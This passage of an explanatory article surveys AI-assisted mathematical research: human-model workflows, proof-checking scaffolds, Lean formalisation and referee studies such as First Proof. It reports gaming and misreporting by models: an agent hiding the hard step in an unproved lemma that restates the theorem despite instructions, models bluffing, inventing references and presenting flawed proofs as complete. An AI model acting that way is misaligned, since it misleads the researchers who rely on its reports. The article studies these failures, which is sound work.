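Dobriban estimated that the work took a few weeks and would otherwise have taken several months. That is a guess, since nobody solved the same problem without a model, but he had been stuck for more than two years. He conceded that specialists in optimal transport might consider the model's techniques standard, but replied that few researchers know all three fields involved. A model trained on a wide range of literature is most useful to someone in his position, who can check its suggestions but doesn't know enough to think of them. The need to check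 them also explains his view that advanced mathematical research with these tools would be practically impossible without years of training.

### Using the loop to choose the question

Dobriban already had a theorem to improve, but Li, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *A Human-AI Collaborative Workflow for Mathematical Discovery*, also used language models to decide what to study. Their main case connects Grover's algorithm with Riemannian optimisation. Grover's algorithm lets a quantum computer find a marked item among N possibilities in about √N steps, or about 1,000 steps for a million items. Riemannian optimisation searches for the best point on a curved space, such as the surface of a sphere.

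The team worked with models in three ways:

- **Choosing a topic.** The researchers began with a rough idea of combining quantum algorithms with optimisation on curved spaces. The model listed possible directions, the background knowledge each required and how feasible each looked. They treated the list as a rough map, and settled on Grover's algorithm after further reading and several more rounds.
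- **Proving a fixed target.** The researchers described their own ideas for a proof, and the model suggested simpler versions of the problem, outlines and possible counterexamples. They then checked the useful parts and rewrote them as lemmas and full proofs.
- **Looking for a theorem.** When they did not yet know what was true, the model proposed statements supported by numerical experiments, or constructions with properties they had specified. One search was for retractions, rules that bring a point back onto the curved space after each step, that would be compatible with Grover's algorithm.

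Some of the criticism here came from calculation. A few lines of code can show that a proposed formula fails for N = 4, so nobody spends time trying to prove it. Passing such a test doesn't prove the formula, and the team used numerical results only to decide what to try next. Li and colleagues considered testing one of the hardest stages to hand over to a model. A model can write the tests, but people still have to run them, look for hidden assumptions and decide whether a statement is ready to prove.

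The study is useful mainly as a record of how the team worked. It includes the prompts, some failed and corrected approaches, and a table separating the paper's new results from those in a companion article. The companion article contains the main mathematical result, that under certain conditions the method gets within ε of the best value in a number of steps proportional to √N log(1/ε). The researchers say they have not tested whether their workflow applies beyond the cases they describe.

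### Seven conversations and four drafts

Verbeken and colleagues used a narrower loop and simpler tools. They set out to prove a specific conjecture about the non-real eigenvalues that can occur in a family of matrices, using an ordinary ChatGPT subscription.

Identifying the exact set of eigenvalues requires two arguments. One shows that no eigenvalue falls outside the proposed region, and the other shows that every point inside it is an eigenvalue of some matrix. A draft that proves only one of these can look finished. The final version gives necessary and sufficient conditions, and constructs matrices whose eigenvalues reach the region's boundary. The team kept readable copies of all seven conversations, along with the four drafts, so others can trace how the proof changed.

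VUB announced that ChatGPT had largely developed the structure of the proof "with minimal human intervention". The experts' contribution may still have been essential, because a long argument can fail without a short correction.

In the follow-up, *On the Spectral Region of n-Cycle Stochastic Matrices*, Verbeken calls the new argument independent but heavily indebted to the earlier result, which supplied the starting point for its geometry.

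### How Alpöge and Claude found the Riemann hypothesis proof

The Riemann hypothesis sets a tight limit on how far the number of primes below a given value can stray from a standard estimate. Anthropic had already tried Claude on it in August 2026. According to a passage from the company's account, quoted by a user on Hacker News, an employee told Claude to try again after an earlier attempt. Claude then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which wrote hundreds of Python scripts. Anthropic says Claude did not settle the hypothesis but produced a new related result and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Two of the company's mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, studied the result.

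The proof that Alpöge released in November came out of a much longer collaboration. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine report of months of repeated, expert-guided work. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Alpöge's own timeline runs just under six weeks, from October 6, when OpenAI announced a related idea, to November 16. Alpöge also mentions "recent months" of work with Claude on a wide range of mathematics, so the longer figure may include earlier projects.

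His starting point was a proof of a similar hypothesis for function fields, a setting where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's version limits the number of solutions to an equation by using a polynomial with a repeated root at every solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 roots, counting repeats, so if each solution is a root repeated 10 times, there can be at most 10 solutions. It is hard to find anything like a repeated root among whole numbers, because a polynomial's root is repeated when the derivative is also zero there, and whole numbers have no obvious derivative.

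Alpöge says he had them combining two very different ideas from a simplified version of the problem, and that he guided Claude to the right setting for using those ideas on the real one. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." His main example concerns theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift would play the role of one repetition of a root. Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts for a sum over the numbers up to X, so a sum up to a million would need 1,000. Alpöge expected this to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) likewise credits Alpöge with guiding the search and Claude with a crucial late suggestion.

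Unlike Alpöge, Dobriban could referee everything his model, GPT-5 Pro, gave him, though it sometimes took days. Alpöge acknowledged that he was not an expert in some of the mathematics that the final argument used, and that parts of his summary paraphrased Claude's. He could choose a promising direction and recognise a striking idea, but he could not vouch for all the steps himself and relied on Lean to check them. His account mostly covers ideas and dates, and it shows less than Dobriban's transcripts about what he asked, how often Claude went wrong and how they recovered.

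### Proofs from a single prompt

Other results needed very little guidance. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture after being told not to give up. The conjecture states that if a network of points joined by lines has no line that is the only connection between two parts, one can always choose closed loops that together cover every line exactly twice. On a cube, for example, the outlines of the six faces do this, because each edge belongs to two faces.

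Liam Price, an amateur who solved an Erdős problem with an answer from ChatGPT, could not have given the model much expert advice. Bhattacharya writes that Price was 23 and had no advanced mathematical training, and that experts thought the method was new. In October 2026 OpenAI released 377 results, and according to Torres most of them came from a single prompt.

A single prompt can still lead to more than one draft. A reasoning model can criticise and revise its own work before it answers, and an agent can run the whole loop with other agents. The August attempt on the Riemann hypothesis involved thousands of commands but very little human input. In such cases the user doesn't take part in the loop.

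Olympiad problems offer a cleaner test of whether repeated criticism helps, because developers can give the same model the same problems with and without it. Engineer's Codex, a software blog, reports such a comparison for MaxProof, a system in which one model writes, checks and fixes proofs. On the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the model scored 27 out of 42 with one attempt and 35 with MaxProof. On the 2026 US olympiad, the scores were 26 and 36. The gain may not come from repairs alone, since a system that searches longer has more chances to find a good proof.

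No similar comparison exists for Alpöge's guidance. Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis in August, when it received little more than encouragement, and succeeded in November, when an expert chose the direction. This suggests the guidance mattered, but the November work also lasted much longer and could draw on ideas published since August.

### The failures that success stories leave out

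Selective publication does not affect whether a proof is correct, so a success story can show that a method worked at least once, and a transcript can show how. Neither can show how often the method works, because people rarely write up conversations that produced no proof.

Dawei Chen's failure is an exception. He and Quentin Gendron needed a formula from number theory for a theorem in algebraic geometry, and could only publish their idea as a conjecture. Chen later spent hours prompting ChatGPT for a proof without success. Briefly's *A New AI Math Startup Just Cracked 4 Previously Unsolved Problems* reports his attempt as part of a story about successes.

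Published accounts of successes also include failures. Dobriban had to abandon some claims, and Li and colleagues document several wrong turns, though they chose which ones to include. Scientific American reported that when models help mathematicians sketch a path to a larger result, the help is often misguided and full of gaps that only an expert can spot.

Selection can also happen within a single problem. For some of its First Proof answers, OpenAI presented the attempt that people judged best out of a few. If a model has, for example, a one-in-three chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, five attempts have an 87% chance of producing at least one correct proof. Someone still has to recognise the correct proof, and a reader who sees only the chosen answer cannot tell how many others were wrong.

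First Proof has also run a stricter test. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the testers knew the AI systems only as A, B, C and D, and the referees did not know which system had written each answer. Two or three referees graded the answers to each question on a four-point scale, from essentially flawless to rejected. Such a test records failures as well as successes, but it measures what a system can do under fixed conditions, not how much an expert gains from weeks of conversation with one. To measure the benefit to experts, researchers would have to choose the problems in advance and publish every attempt, including those that end like Chen's.

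## Scaffolding: roles, standing prompts, memory and tools

Software can take over much of what Dobriban did himself, such as checking answers and tracking down references. Researchers call what they build around a model for this purpose, without changing the model, scaffolding or a harness. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes a harness as a system that gives the model everything it needs at each step and nothing irrelevant or misleading. ChatGPT and Claude Code come with general-purpose harnesses. Liu, a mathematician at Stanford, helped build several specifically for proofs.

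### What each part is for

Separate roles help because a model that has just written a proof often overlooks its flaws. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, found that a model could recognise flaws it had previously missed when they separated its finished answer from its working and prompted it suitably. They suggest that the model misses flaws because training may encourage it to guess or bluff, and because a long stretch of working may make a wrong conclusion look well supported. Many systems therefore use one copy of a model as the prover and another as the verifier. In Rethlas, one of Liu's systems, the prover keeps its context from round to round, including dead ends, while each verifier starts with a new context containing only the proof and its references.

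Standing prompts are instructions that apply to any problem, such as "verify with code" or "you are an extremely strict reviewer". They make up for a model's poor judgement about what to do next. Rethlas stores such advice in short files that the model loads when they seem relevant. The advice in one file is to construct a simpler case, check that it meets all the theorem's assumptions, and see whether the conclusion holds.

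Models don't always follow these instructions. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, found that their agent often hid the hard part of a problem in an unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words. Telling it not to didn't help. Restricting what an agent can do is more dependable. In Danus, a larger system of Liu's, the planning agent has no tool for adding results to the shared collection of proved facts.

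Notes kept in files compensate for the limited context window. Danus keeps verified facts apart from shared ideas and from each agent's scratch work, so an agent can't mistake a promising guess for a theorem. It also records which facts depend on which, so it can withdraw a fact that turns out to be wrong, along with everything built on it.

Running programs helps test formulas on small cases, as Li and colleagues did, but it may help less with ordinary calculation. Feng and colleagues found that access to Python reduced Gemini's computational errors only slightly, presumably because Gemini already made few.

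Literature search reduces invented references. Without internet access, the model Feng and colleagues tested cited a nonexistent paper to support a claim about knots. After training in the use of search, it made up far fewer papers but still misquoted real ones. In one answer, it attributed a "classical result" to a 1976 paper that does not contain it.

To prevent this, Rethlas requires the full statement of every outside result. That rule once caused an error when a proof needed a theorem from a copyrighted book. Quoting the theorem would have meant reproducing protected text, so the agent cited a freely available survey, but the survey's version lacked the part that the proof needed.

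### Vibe Reasoning and the tiling problem

In Problem 6 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, contestants had to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed, without overlaps, on a 2,025 by 2,025 grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. On a 4 by 4 grid the answer is five, with a 2 by 2 tile in the middle and four 1 by 2 tiles around it like the sails of a windmill. Only about six of the 600 contestants solved the full problem, and the AI systems with published results scored zero on it.

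Wu and colleagues solved it with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and a person who gave prompts. The successful route went as follows, with n for the number of rows:

1. The person asked GPT-5 for the answer. It confidently gave 4,048, from the formula 2n − 2.
2. The person asked for a program that would find the exact minimum on small grids. For n = 4 the program found 5 and the formula gave 6, so GPT-5 dropped the formula. Its next one was also wrong.
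3. The person pointed out that 2,025 is 45² and suggested looking at perfect squares. GPT-5 found tilings with 5, 12, 21 and 32 tiles for n = 4, 9, 16 and 25. These fit n + 2√n − 3, which gives the correct answer, 2,112.
4. The person gave this formula to Gemini 3 Pro and asked for a proof that fewer tiles could not be enough.
5. Gemini tested its construction with code and wrote out the proof.

Gemini's proof selects covered squares so that any rectangle containing two of them also contains an uncovered square. No tile can then cover two selected squares, so there must be at least as many tiles as selected squares. To find enough squares to select, Gemini listed the column of the uncovered square in each row. By a theorem of Erdős and Szekeres, the lengths of the longest increasing and longest decreasing subsequences of this list multiply to at least n. Their sum is therefore at least 2√n,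 which gives the formula's 2√n term.

In the published extract, Gemini's construction worked for 98 of 100 random arrangements on a 10 by 10 grid, and its output described the bound as established. This was premature, because a lower bound has to hold for every arrangement. Gemini's final version contains a detailed argument by cases, and Wu and colleagues note that the argument's geometry agrees with a published human solution.

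The effort took several attempts and produced over 24,000 lines of recorded interaction. An early attempt to use Lean failed. GPT-5 repeatedly failed to prove the lower bound, and one of its schemes failed every test. Gemini had the opposite weakness. It could prove the right answer but gave a wrong one, 3,037, when it had to find the answer alone. Wu and colleagues also learned to have the models keep files of notes, including a summary of confirmed results and a record of failed approaches. Earlier sessions with few notes often lost information when the person switched models. The session that found the answer referred to such files about 106 times.

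*Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026) describes a similar division of work between models. Gemini wrote a proof, which Claude Code used as the blueprint for 10,000 lines of Lean. The mathematician in charge found Gemini's later advice much less useful because Claude could usually do the mathematics itself.

### Do the hints give away the solution?

Wu and colleagues named their method for the intuitive, non-expert guidance they wanted people to give. But one early prompt asked how the Erdős–Szekeres theorem might help, and another suggested which squares to select for the proof. Later prompts were more generic, such as a request to "propose 5 different strategies" or to check a construction with code. Wu and colleagues say that in the successful run the person never provided mathematical content.

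Their appendix casts doubt on this. In the full record, the person seems to have told Gemini directly to use the method of selected squares, to save time after earlier failures. Some hints about increasing and decreasing sequences were still specific to the problem. Wu and colleagues believe Gemini could have found the method by working through its own list of strategies, but they don't report a run in which it did.

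A hint can be considered generic if someone could have written it before seeing the problem. "Check with code" is generic by this test, but "Focus on perfect squares" is not. A general instruction to look for anything special about the numbers in the question might still have led GPT-5 to focus on them.

Even a generic prompt can leak information through its timing. Someone who knows the solution can wait to say "this seems wrong" until the model goes wrong, and solutions to problem 6 had been public for months. Researchers could avoid this by deciding in advance which prompts to send and when. Wu and colleagues are working on an automated version, which would be a step in that direction.

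Google DeepMind put general hints on how to approach olympiad problems into the instructions of the model that won gold at the 2025 olympiad, according to a company statement that Willison quotes. Such hints may well raise a score, but if the developers wrote them before the contest, they could not have revealed the answer to a particular question.

Experts can sometimes test whether their hints on a research problem were necessary by running the system without them. Liu describes such a comparison for Pharos, the successor to Danus. Pharos found a new proof of a result in algebraic geometry in 19 hours 57 minutes without help, and the same proof in 11 hours 38 minutes with hints from experts at the start. It therefore did not need the hints to find the proof. They may have saved about eight hours, but with only one run of each kind, some of the difference could be luck.

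### Provers, verifiers and one human check

Le Duc and Liberti (2025), in *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*, kept people out of the loop until the end. Their procedure has four steps:

1. A prover, which is a copy of GPT-5 that can run Python, writes a proof in ordinary mathematical language.
2. A verifier, another copy, answers yes or no. With a no, it has to explain the logical flaws but must not suggest repairs.
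3. After a no, a new prover receives the theorem, the rejected proof and the objections. It makes the smallest repair it can or writes a different proof. The loop ends after 15 rounds at most.
4. After a yes, GPT-5 translates the proof into Lean. A person confirms that the assumptions and conclusion in Lean match the original theorem, and then Lean checks the proof.

Le Duc and Liberti used two verifiers in turn, with slightly different prompts, to catch more mistakes. They used each copy of GPT-5 only once, which kept the context window from filling up. They hoped this would also stop a prover from sticking to its earlier ideas.

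The system produced proofs for five of the six 2025 olympiad problems, taking three to nine rounds for each, and failed on problem 6. Le Duc and Liberti judged all five proofs correct, but only one had a Lean certificate when they published their results.

They also tried 66 conjectures about cyclic numbers. A number n is cyclic if it has no factor in common with the count of smaller numbers that share no factor with n. For example, 15 is cyclic because eight smaller numbers share no factor with it, and 15 and 8 have no common factor. The system proposed proofs or refutations for 20 of the conjectures. The mathematician Carl Pomerance had already settled five of these, which leaves 15, although Le Duc and Liberti give the figure as 17.

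Le Duc and Liberti warn readers not to assume any of these proofs are correct yet, because experts had already found errors in some that the two had believed. GPT-5 was also poor at writing Lean, so a person had to write much of the code. To save time, Le Duc and Liberti at first told their coding agent to replace any step it could find on the web with an axiom, so Lean checked only part of the proof.

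Even a complete Lean check would not have shown that the written proof was correct. Le Duc and Liberti point out that their procedure guarantees only the Lean version, because nobody compares the two arguments line by line. For one conjecture in their results, they list a Lean certificate but consider the written proof wrong.

### Generate, verify and revise

Feng and colleagues built Aletheia, Google DeepMind's research agent, on the company's Gemini Deep Think model. A generator proposes a solution, a verifier checks it, and a reviser repairs it, all in ordinary mathematical language. After the verifier's check, the system can accept the solution, send it to the reviser for minor fixes or, if the flaw is critical, return to the generator and start again (Google DeepMind, 2026). Starting again matters because, as Dobriban found, a model asked to repair a bad argument may just keep making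 it longer.

Aletheia reports failure if the verifier hasn't approved a solution after a fixed number of attempts. It answered fewer than 60% of a set of PhD-level exercises, and over 82% of those answers were correct. Feng and colleagues say that reporting failure made working with Aletheia more efficient, since they spent less time reading bad proofs. According to InfoQ (2026), Aletheia's developers suspect that many mathematicians would accept a system that solves fewer problems if its answers were more accurate.

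Open problems were much harder. In December 2025 the team ran Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems then listed as open. Its verifier spared people from reading hundreds of failed attempts and left 212 possible solutions. Experts could grade 200 of them and found 137 fundamentally wrong. Another 50 were technically correct but answered a question that Erdős hadn't meant to ask, often a trivial one. Only 13 answered the intended question, and some of those repeated solutions already in the literature.

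*QED* (2026) describes an open-source multi-agent system that also works without human help. The system produced complete solutions to 5 of 18 research projects that experts had proposed, in fields including algebraic geometry and probability.

### A blueprint that a mathematician can steer

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed *MathCoPilot* to keep the mathematician in charge throughout. They argue that systems that deliver a finished proof leave the user with a lot of text to read and no good way to intervene halfway through. MathCoPilot instead displays the proof as a flowchart, which they call a blueprint.

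The mathematician first states a theorem. One agent suggests several strategies, which the mathematician can edit, combine or reject. After the mathematician chooses one, another agent splits it into small steps and draws the flowchart, with arrows from each step to those that depend on it. Each step is marked as open, in progress or verified. The mathematician can click on a step to change it, ask for an explanation or hand it to a proving agent. If the step is too hard, the process starts again for that step alone, with new strategies and a smaller flowchart. Another agent translates finished steps into Lean, leaving `sorry` in place of the rest. When no steps remain open, the last agent turns the steps into a single readable proof.

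Zhang and colleagues began their evaluation with the narrower question of whether a model should write an ordinary proof before attempting one in Lean. They gave 21 undergraduate-level problems to Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models succeeded in 10 of 63 attempts when they worked directly from the Lean statement, and in 20 when they wrote an ordinary proof first. The improvement was greatest in differentiation, where successes rose from zero to six out of nine attempts. On integrals and on sequences and series, neither method produced a successful attempt.

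Zhang and colleagues next gave the full system 12 problems that GPT-5.4 had failed to solve. It solved nine at the first attempt and a tenth after breaking a difficult step into smaller ones. For the tenth, the system also changed the theorem, because the original used rounded numbers in a way that made the claim unreliable. It proved an exact formula and then showed separately that the rounded numbers were close. Zhang and colleagues don't compare these results with letting GPT-5.4 alone try again for as long.

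The last test used two theorems about numerical methods for partial differential equations, which describe things like waves and fluids. Lean accepted 12 of 20 attempts. But Mathlib contained little of the necessary theory, so the successful proofs assumed the difficult facts as axioms, and Lean checked only that the conclusion followed from them. The wording of the formal statement made a large difference. All six attempts that started from Claude's version succeeded, compared with two of the eight that started from GPT-5.4's.

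These results provide little evidence on whether it helps to have a mathematician steer the blueprint. To measure that, researchers would have to compare mathematicians working with and without it, and Zhang and colleagues leave controlled user studies to future work.

### Do stronger models still need scaffolding?

Several groups have compared a heavily scaffolded system with a simpler one that uses the same or a closely related model.

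| Test | Simpler setup | More scaffolding |
|---|---|---|
| 13 Erdős problems (Feng and colleagues) | Deep Think solved 8, with about twice the computing | Aletheia solved all 13 |
| 9 Erdős problems (Tsoukalas and colleagues) | A basic loop with Lean solved all 9 | The full system solved all 9, more cheaply on two of them |
| A result in algebraic geometry (Liu) | GPT-6 Astra Pro found no proof, even with expert guidance | Pharos, using GPT-6 Astra, found one in about 20 hours |

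The comparisons on Erdős problems are biased towards the more elaborate systems, because the researchers used only problems that those systems had already solved. Deep Think might have solved others that Aletheia missed. Feng and colleagues also report a fairer test on 30 olympiad-style problems not selected this way. Aletheia scored 95%, higher than Deep Think with any amount of computing they tried.

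Tsoukalas and colleagues found, more surprisingly, that a basic loop could solve all nine Erdős problems that their full AlphaProof Nexus system had solved. In the basic loop, separate copies of Gemini write Lean code and correct it using Lean's error messages. The full system lets many copies of Gemini build on a shared pool of partial proofs, which other models rank by how promising they look. It can also call on AlphaProof, a specialised prover. The team chose the full system for their run on 353 Erdős problems because simpler designs had done poorly on competition questions, and they tried the basic loop on the nine solved problems afterwards.

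The full system cost a half to a fifth as much as the basic loop on two of the harder problems, but about twice as much on most of the others. With smaller models, the basic loop solved none of the nine problems. These problems therefore required a strong model, while the extra machinery mostly affected the cost. Tsoukalas and colleagues expect the full system's remaining advantage to shrink as models improve.

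The tiling problem is further evidence of this. By January 2026, about a month after Wu and colleagues described their solution, Feng and colleagues had a newer version of Deep Think that could solve the problem with only minor changes to the prompt, though it used an enormous amount of computation. They caution that the problem had been public for six months, so the model may have seen a solution.

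Liu's comparisons are more favourable to scaffolding, but they are individual cases chosen by someone who helped build the systems. The agents also worked for hours or days, while a model in an ordinary chat window usually stops much sooner. Some of their success may therefore come from extra computing rather than better organisation.

Liu's group stopped needing some parts of its system as it moved from Danus to Pharos. Danus, released in July 2026, gave its agents tasks that took about ten minutes each. For one theorem it proved 3,157 facts, of which the proof needed 499. For Pharos in September, the group switched to GPT-6 Astra and gave each agent a harder task lasting one or two hours. It also removed a second model that Danus had used for expert advice. The algebraic geometry proof took only 273 facts, four of which appear in the final version.

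Liu expects detailed instructions and search tricks to become unnecessary as models improve. He expects separate roles and limits on what each agent reads to last longer, because even a very strong model needs them when a project is too large for its context window. The basic loop that Tsoukalas and colleagues tested fits this prediction. It had no shared pool or specialised prover, but Lean checked its proofs, and whenever a session ended without a proof, the model wrote down what it had learned for the next session.

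## How well people and models find errors in written proofs

If nobody has translated a written proof into Lean, confidence in it depends on the people and models that have read it, and both miss errors. Since 2025, several groups have measured how often they do, mostly on proofs written by models, which can be harder to check than a colleague's.

### Where the errors hide

A student's writing often becomes confused where the student got lost, but a model's prose usually stays smooth when its argument fails. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that referees repeatedly found AI-written answers to research questions that covered routine parts in great detail and rushed through the hardest step, sometimes saying that it followed from "standard arguments". One readable answer spent a long time on easy material, then gave the main difficulty a single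 vague paragraph, which cited several important works that had nothing to do with the claim.

Referees found missing or wrong references in more than half of the answers. In one of the worst cases, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had to prove a statement about maps between four-dimensional boxes, a problem set by Larry Guth of MIT. It quoted essentially the same statement as a theorem from one of Guth's earlier papers and easily deduced the answer. The paper contains no such theorem, but a reader who trusted the reference would have found little else to object to.

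In other errors, the model slightly overstates a real theorem. In an answer about a heat equation with random disturbances, the same model cited a result as true everywhere when it is true only almost everywhere, meaning that any exceptions have a total size of zero. Dealing with those exceptions was the main difficulty of the problem. Abouzaid and colleagues thought a non-expert would struggle to isolate this error.

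A model can also overstate what it proved earlier in a solution. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) discusses an olympiad solution in which a model proved that a set of numbers couldn't contain both d and −d, but later argued as though all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition but not the second.

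In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026), a mathematician at Université Paris Cité, worries most about passages where an extra assumption slips in or a theorem doesn't apply to the case at hand. He finds that models can surround one such mistake with a lot of sensible mathematics, so he is more suspicious of an AI argument than of one from a colleague whose work he knows.

Fluent technical language in a model's proof misleads readers, who normally take it as a sign that the writer understands the terms. As Mohammed Abouzaid told Scientific American, "No human who would know what all these words mean would make this mistake!"

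### The Open Proof Corpus

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) is an early large study of such errors. It contains 5,062 proofs by six models, covering 1,010 competition problems, most of them at high-school level. Thirteen judges, all of whom had competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it, marked the proofs as correct or incorrect. They could pass a proof with small slips if it would have earned at least five of the seven points in a contest.

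The judges accepted 43% of the proofs. Of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, only 114 contained a statement that the model could not solve the problem, and all but five of those came from OpenAI's o3. On problems with a numerical answer, when the judges required a valid proof as well as a correct answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by 8% and o3's fell by almost 30%.

To check the judges' reliability, Dekoninck and colleagues had two judges mark the same proof in about a tenth of cases. The two agreed 90.4% of the time, almost exactly the rate expected if each judge is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the other (both right in 90.25% of cases and both wrong in 0.25%). Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error. If judges tend to overlook the same errors, they will agree on wrong verdicts more often, and the true error rate is higher than 5%.

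Dekoninck and colleagues also asked models to judge 293 of the proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the human verdict 85.4% of the time, or 88.1% when it judged each proof five times and the majority verdict counted. In a further comparison, three of the four models were least accurate when judging their own proofs. Gemini, for example, correctly judged 79% of its own proofs and 92% of o3's.

Much of this is now out of date. The best model in the corpus solved fewer than a fifth of the problems from the olympiad's shortlist, and a month later AI systems reached the gold-medal standard. In June 2025 the best specialised Lean prover solved less than 8% of problems from the Putnam, an American undergraduate contest, while Gemini wrote correct ordinary proofs for 83% of a sample. Seventeen months later, Alpöge and Claude had a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

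The human error rate probably hasn't changed much, but it applies to competition solutions. These are usually easier to check than research proofs because they are short and the judges often had an official solution for comparison.

### Three rounds of First Proof

In February 2026, for the first round of First Proof, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published ten questions from their own unpublished research (*First Proof*, 2026) and kept the answers encrypted for a week. Anyone could try the questions, and mathematicians discussed the results on a message board. According to Scientific American, five of OpenAI's answers appeared to be correct, as did six from Google DeepMind's Aletheia, though experts disagreed about one of the six. The best public models had solved two of the questions in earlier tests, and outside groups using those models solved only one more.

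These scores are an informal consensus, because nobody graded the answers systematically. The organisers found some answers nearly impossible to check, according to Harvard FAS. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) also says that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

The organisers therefore ran the next test themselves. In June, four systems each had 24 hours to answer ten new questions without human help. About 30 specialists then met at Harvard to referee the answers blind, as described earlier, and an editorial board decided each answer's final grade on the four-point scale.

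The most important boundary was between the two middle grades, minor and major revisions. The organisers asked referees to treat a mathematical error as minor if they would trust a knowledgeable mathematician to correct it without anyone checking the correction. Poor writing and missing references could not lower a correct, comprehensible proof below minor revisions.

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected |
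|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| UCLA Moonshot | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Princeton Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

The first two grades count as passes, so 17 of the 39 answers passed. ProofCouncil has only nine answers because of a technical fault. The organisers thought it would plausibly have passed the missing question, so *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) gives the best score as "six or seven". Technical problems also affected Momus.

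Even correct answers were hard for the referees to check. One referee judged a proof essentially flawless but found it difficult to check line by line because its technical arguments were so tangled and unmotivated. The referees spent a long time trying to fill the gap in another answer and still disagreed about whether to reject it or ask for major revisions.

In the October round, wrong answers could lose marks, while a blank or an answer presented as partial scored zero for correctness. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that this scoring takes into account the burden of reading an incorrect proof. The change discouraged systems from presenting doubtful proofs as complete, and First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) shows that Anthropic's system Siege left some questions unanswered.

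The results were much better than in June, with ProofCouncil solving nine of the ten problems and GPT-6 Astra solving seven without extra scaffolding, according to First Proof (2026). Part of the improvement could come from the new questions and marking scheme, so the two rounds' scores aren't strictly comparable. The writing was still weak. Only four of Astra's ten answers had adequate references, and a third of ProofCouncil's received a negative average score for exposition. A reader in late 2026 is therefore less likely to be given a wrong proof, but may still find it hard to tell whether a proof is correct.

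### Is a flawed proof worth repairing?

Emily Riehl has argued that mathematicians can often repair a flawed human proof because its author had more evidence for the theorem than appears in the proof. The author might have worked through many examples or seen a similar argument succeed in a simpler setting. That evidence remains when someone finds a gap. Wiles, for example, had good reason to think he could get around the gap in his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. With a model's proof, there may be no evidence beyond the text, in which case a bad step leaves no reason to believe the rest.

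First Proof's grades offer a rough test of this. Of the 22 answers that failed in June, the referees thought three had a workable strategy that needed substantial repair. They gave the other 19 a grade of reject, which was meant for strategies that were not clearly salvageable. Two of these tried to prove the opposite of the truth, and another relied on an invented definition. An answer to a probability question depended on an inequality that the model wrongly attributed to the literature. A slightly weaker version of that inequality is an open conjecture, so repairing the proof would mean solving a problem that may be harder than the original.

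This supports Riehl's argument, but less strongly than it appears from the numbers. Some of the rejected answers were openly incomplete, so they weren't really flawed proofs. In another, the referees believed the unproved claim was probably true. There was also no comparison group of flawed human proofs. The question contributors revised some of their own solutions after a referee had read them, but the organisers were only looking for problems with a known solution.

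Later evidence points the other way. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that by October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs in its big October release, while 14 others had needed repairs. Most of the flawed proofs found by then were therefore repairable. But OpenAI had chosen these proofs for publication, so they were presumably much better than a typical failed attempt.

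A model can also have evidence that isn't in the written proof, such as thousands of numerical tests it ran before attempting a proof. Riehl's argument is a good reason to distrust a model's answer when we don't know how the model reached it, but a weaker reason to discard an answer when the model's records contain evidence that the theorem is likely to be true.

### What another referee adds

Checking can make a long proof much more likely to be sound, even if it misses some flaws. Suppose a proof has 40 steps, and each has a 2% chance of being flawed, independently of the others. The chance that all 40 are sound is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. Now suppose a referee finds 70% of the flaws and the author correctly repairs all of those. The chance that a given step is still flawed falls to 0.6%, and the chance that the whole proof is sound rises to 0.994⁴⁰, or about 79%.

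| Checking | Chance that a given step is still flawed | Chance that the whole proof is sound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 45% |
| One referee | 0.6% | 79% |
| Two independent referees | 0.18% | 93% |
| Two referees with the same blind spots | 0.6% | 79% |

A second referee helps only by finding flaws that the first one missed. It also finds 70% of those if it is independent, but none if it has exactly the same blind spots, however confidently it approves the proof. Most real pairs probably fall in between. For example, if the second referee found 35% of the remaining flaws, the proof would be sound about 86% of the time.

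The 70% is an assumption, but it is close to what Barkallah and colleagues measured for a model under good conditions. They took 16 answers that the referees had agreed on in First Proof's June round. Three were correct, and the other 13 contained 24 errors in total. GPT-5.5 had to explain what was wrong with each answer and then, in a separate role as judge, compare these explanations with the errors the referees had reported.

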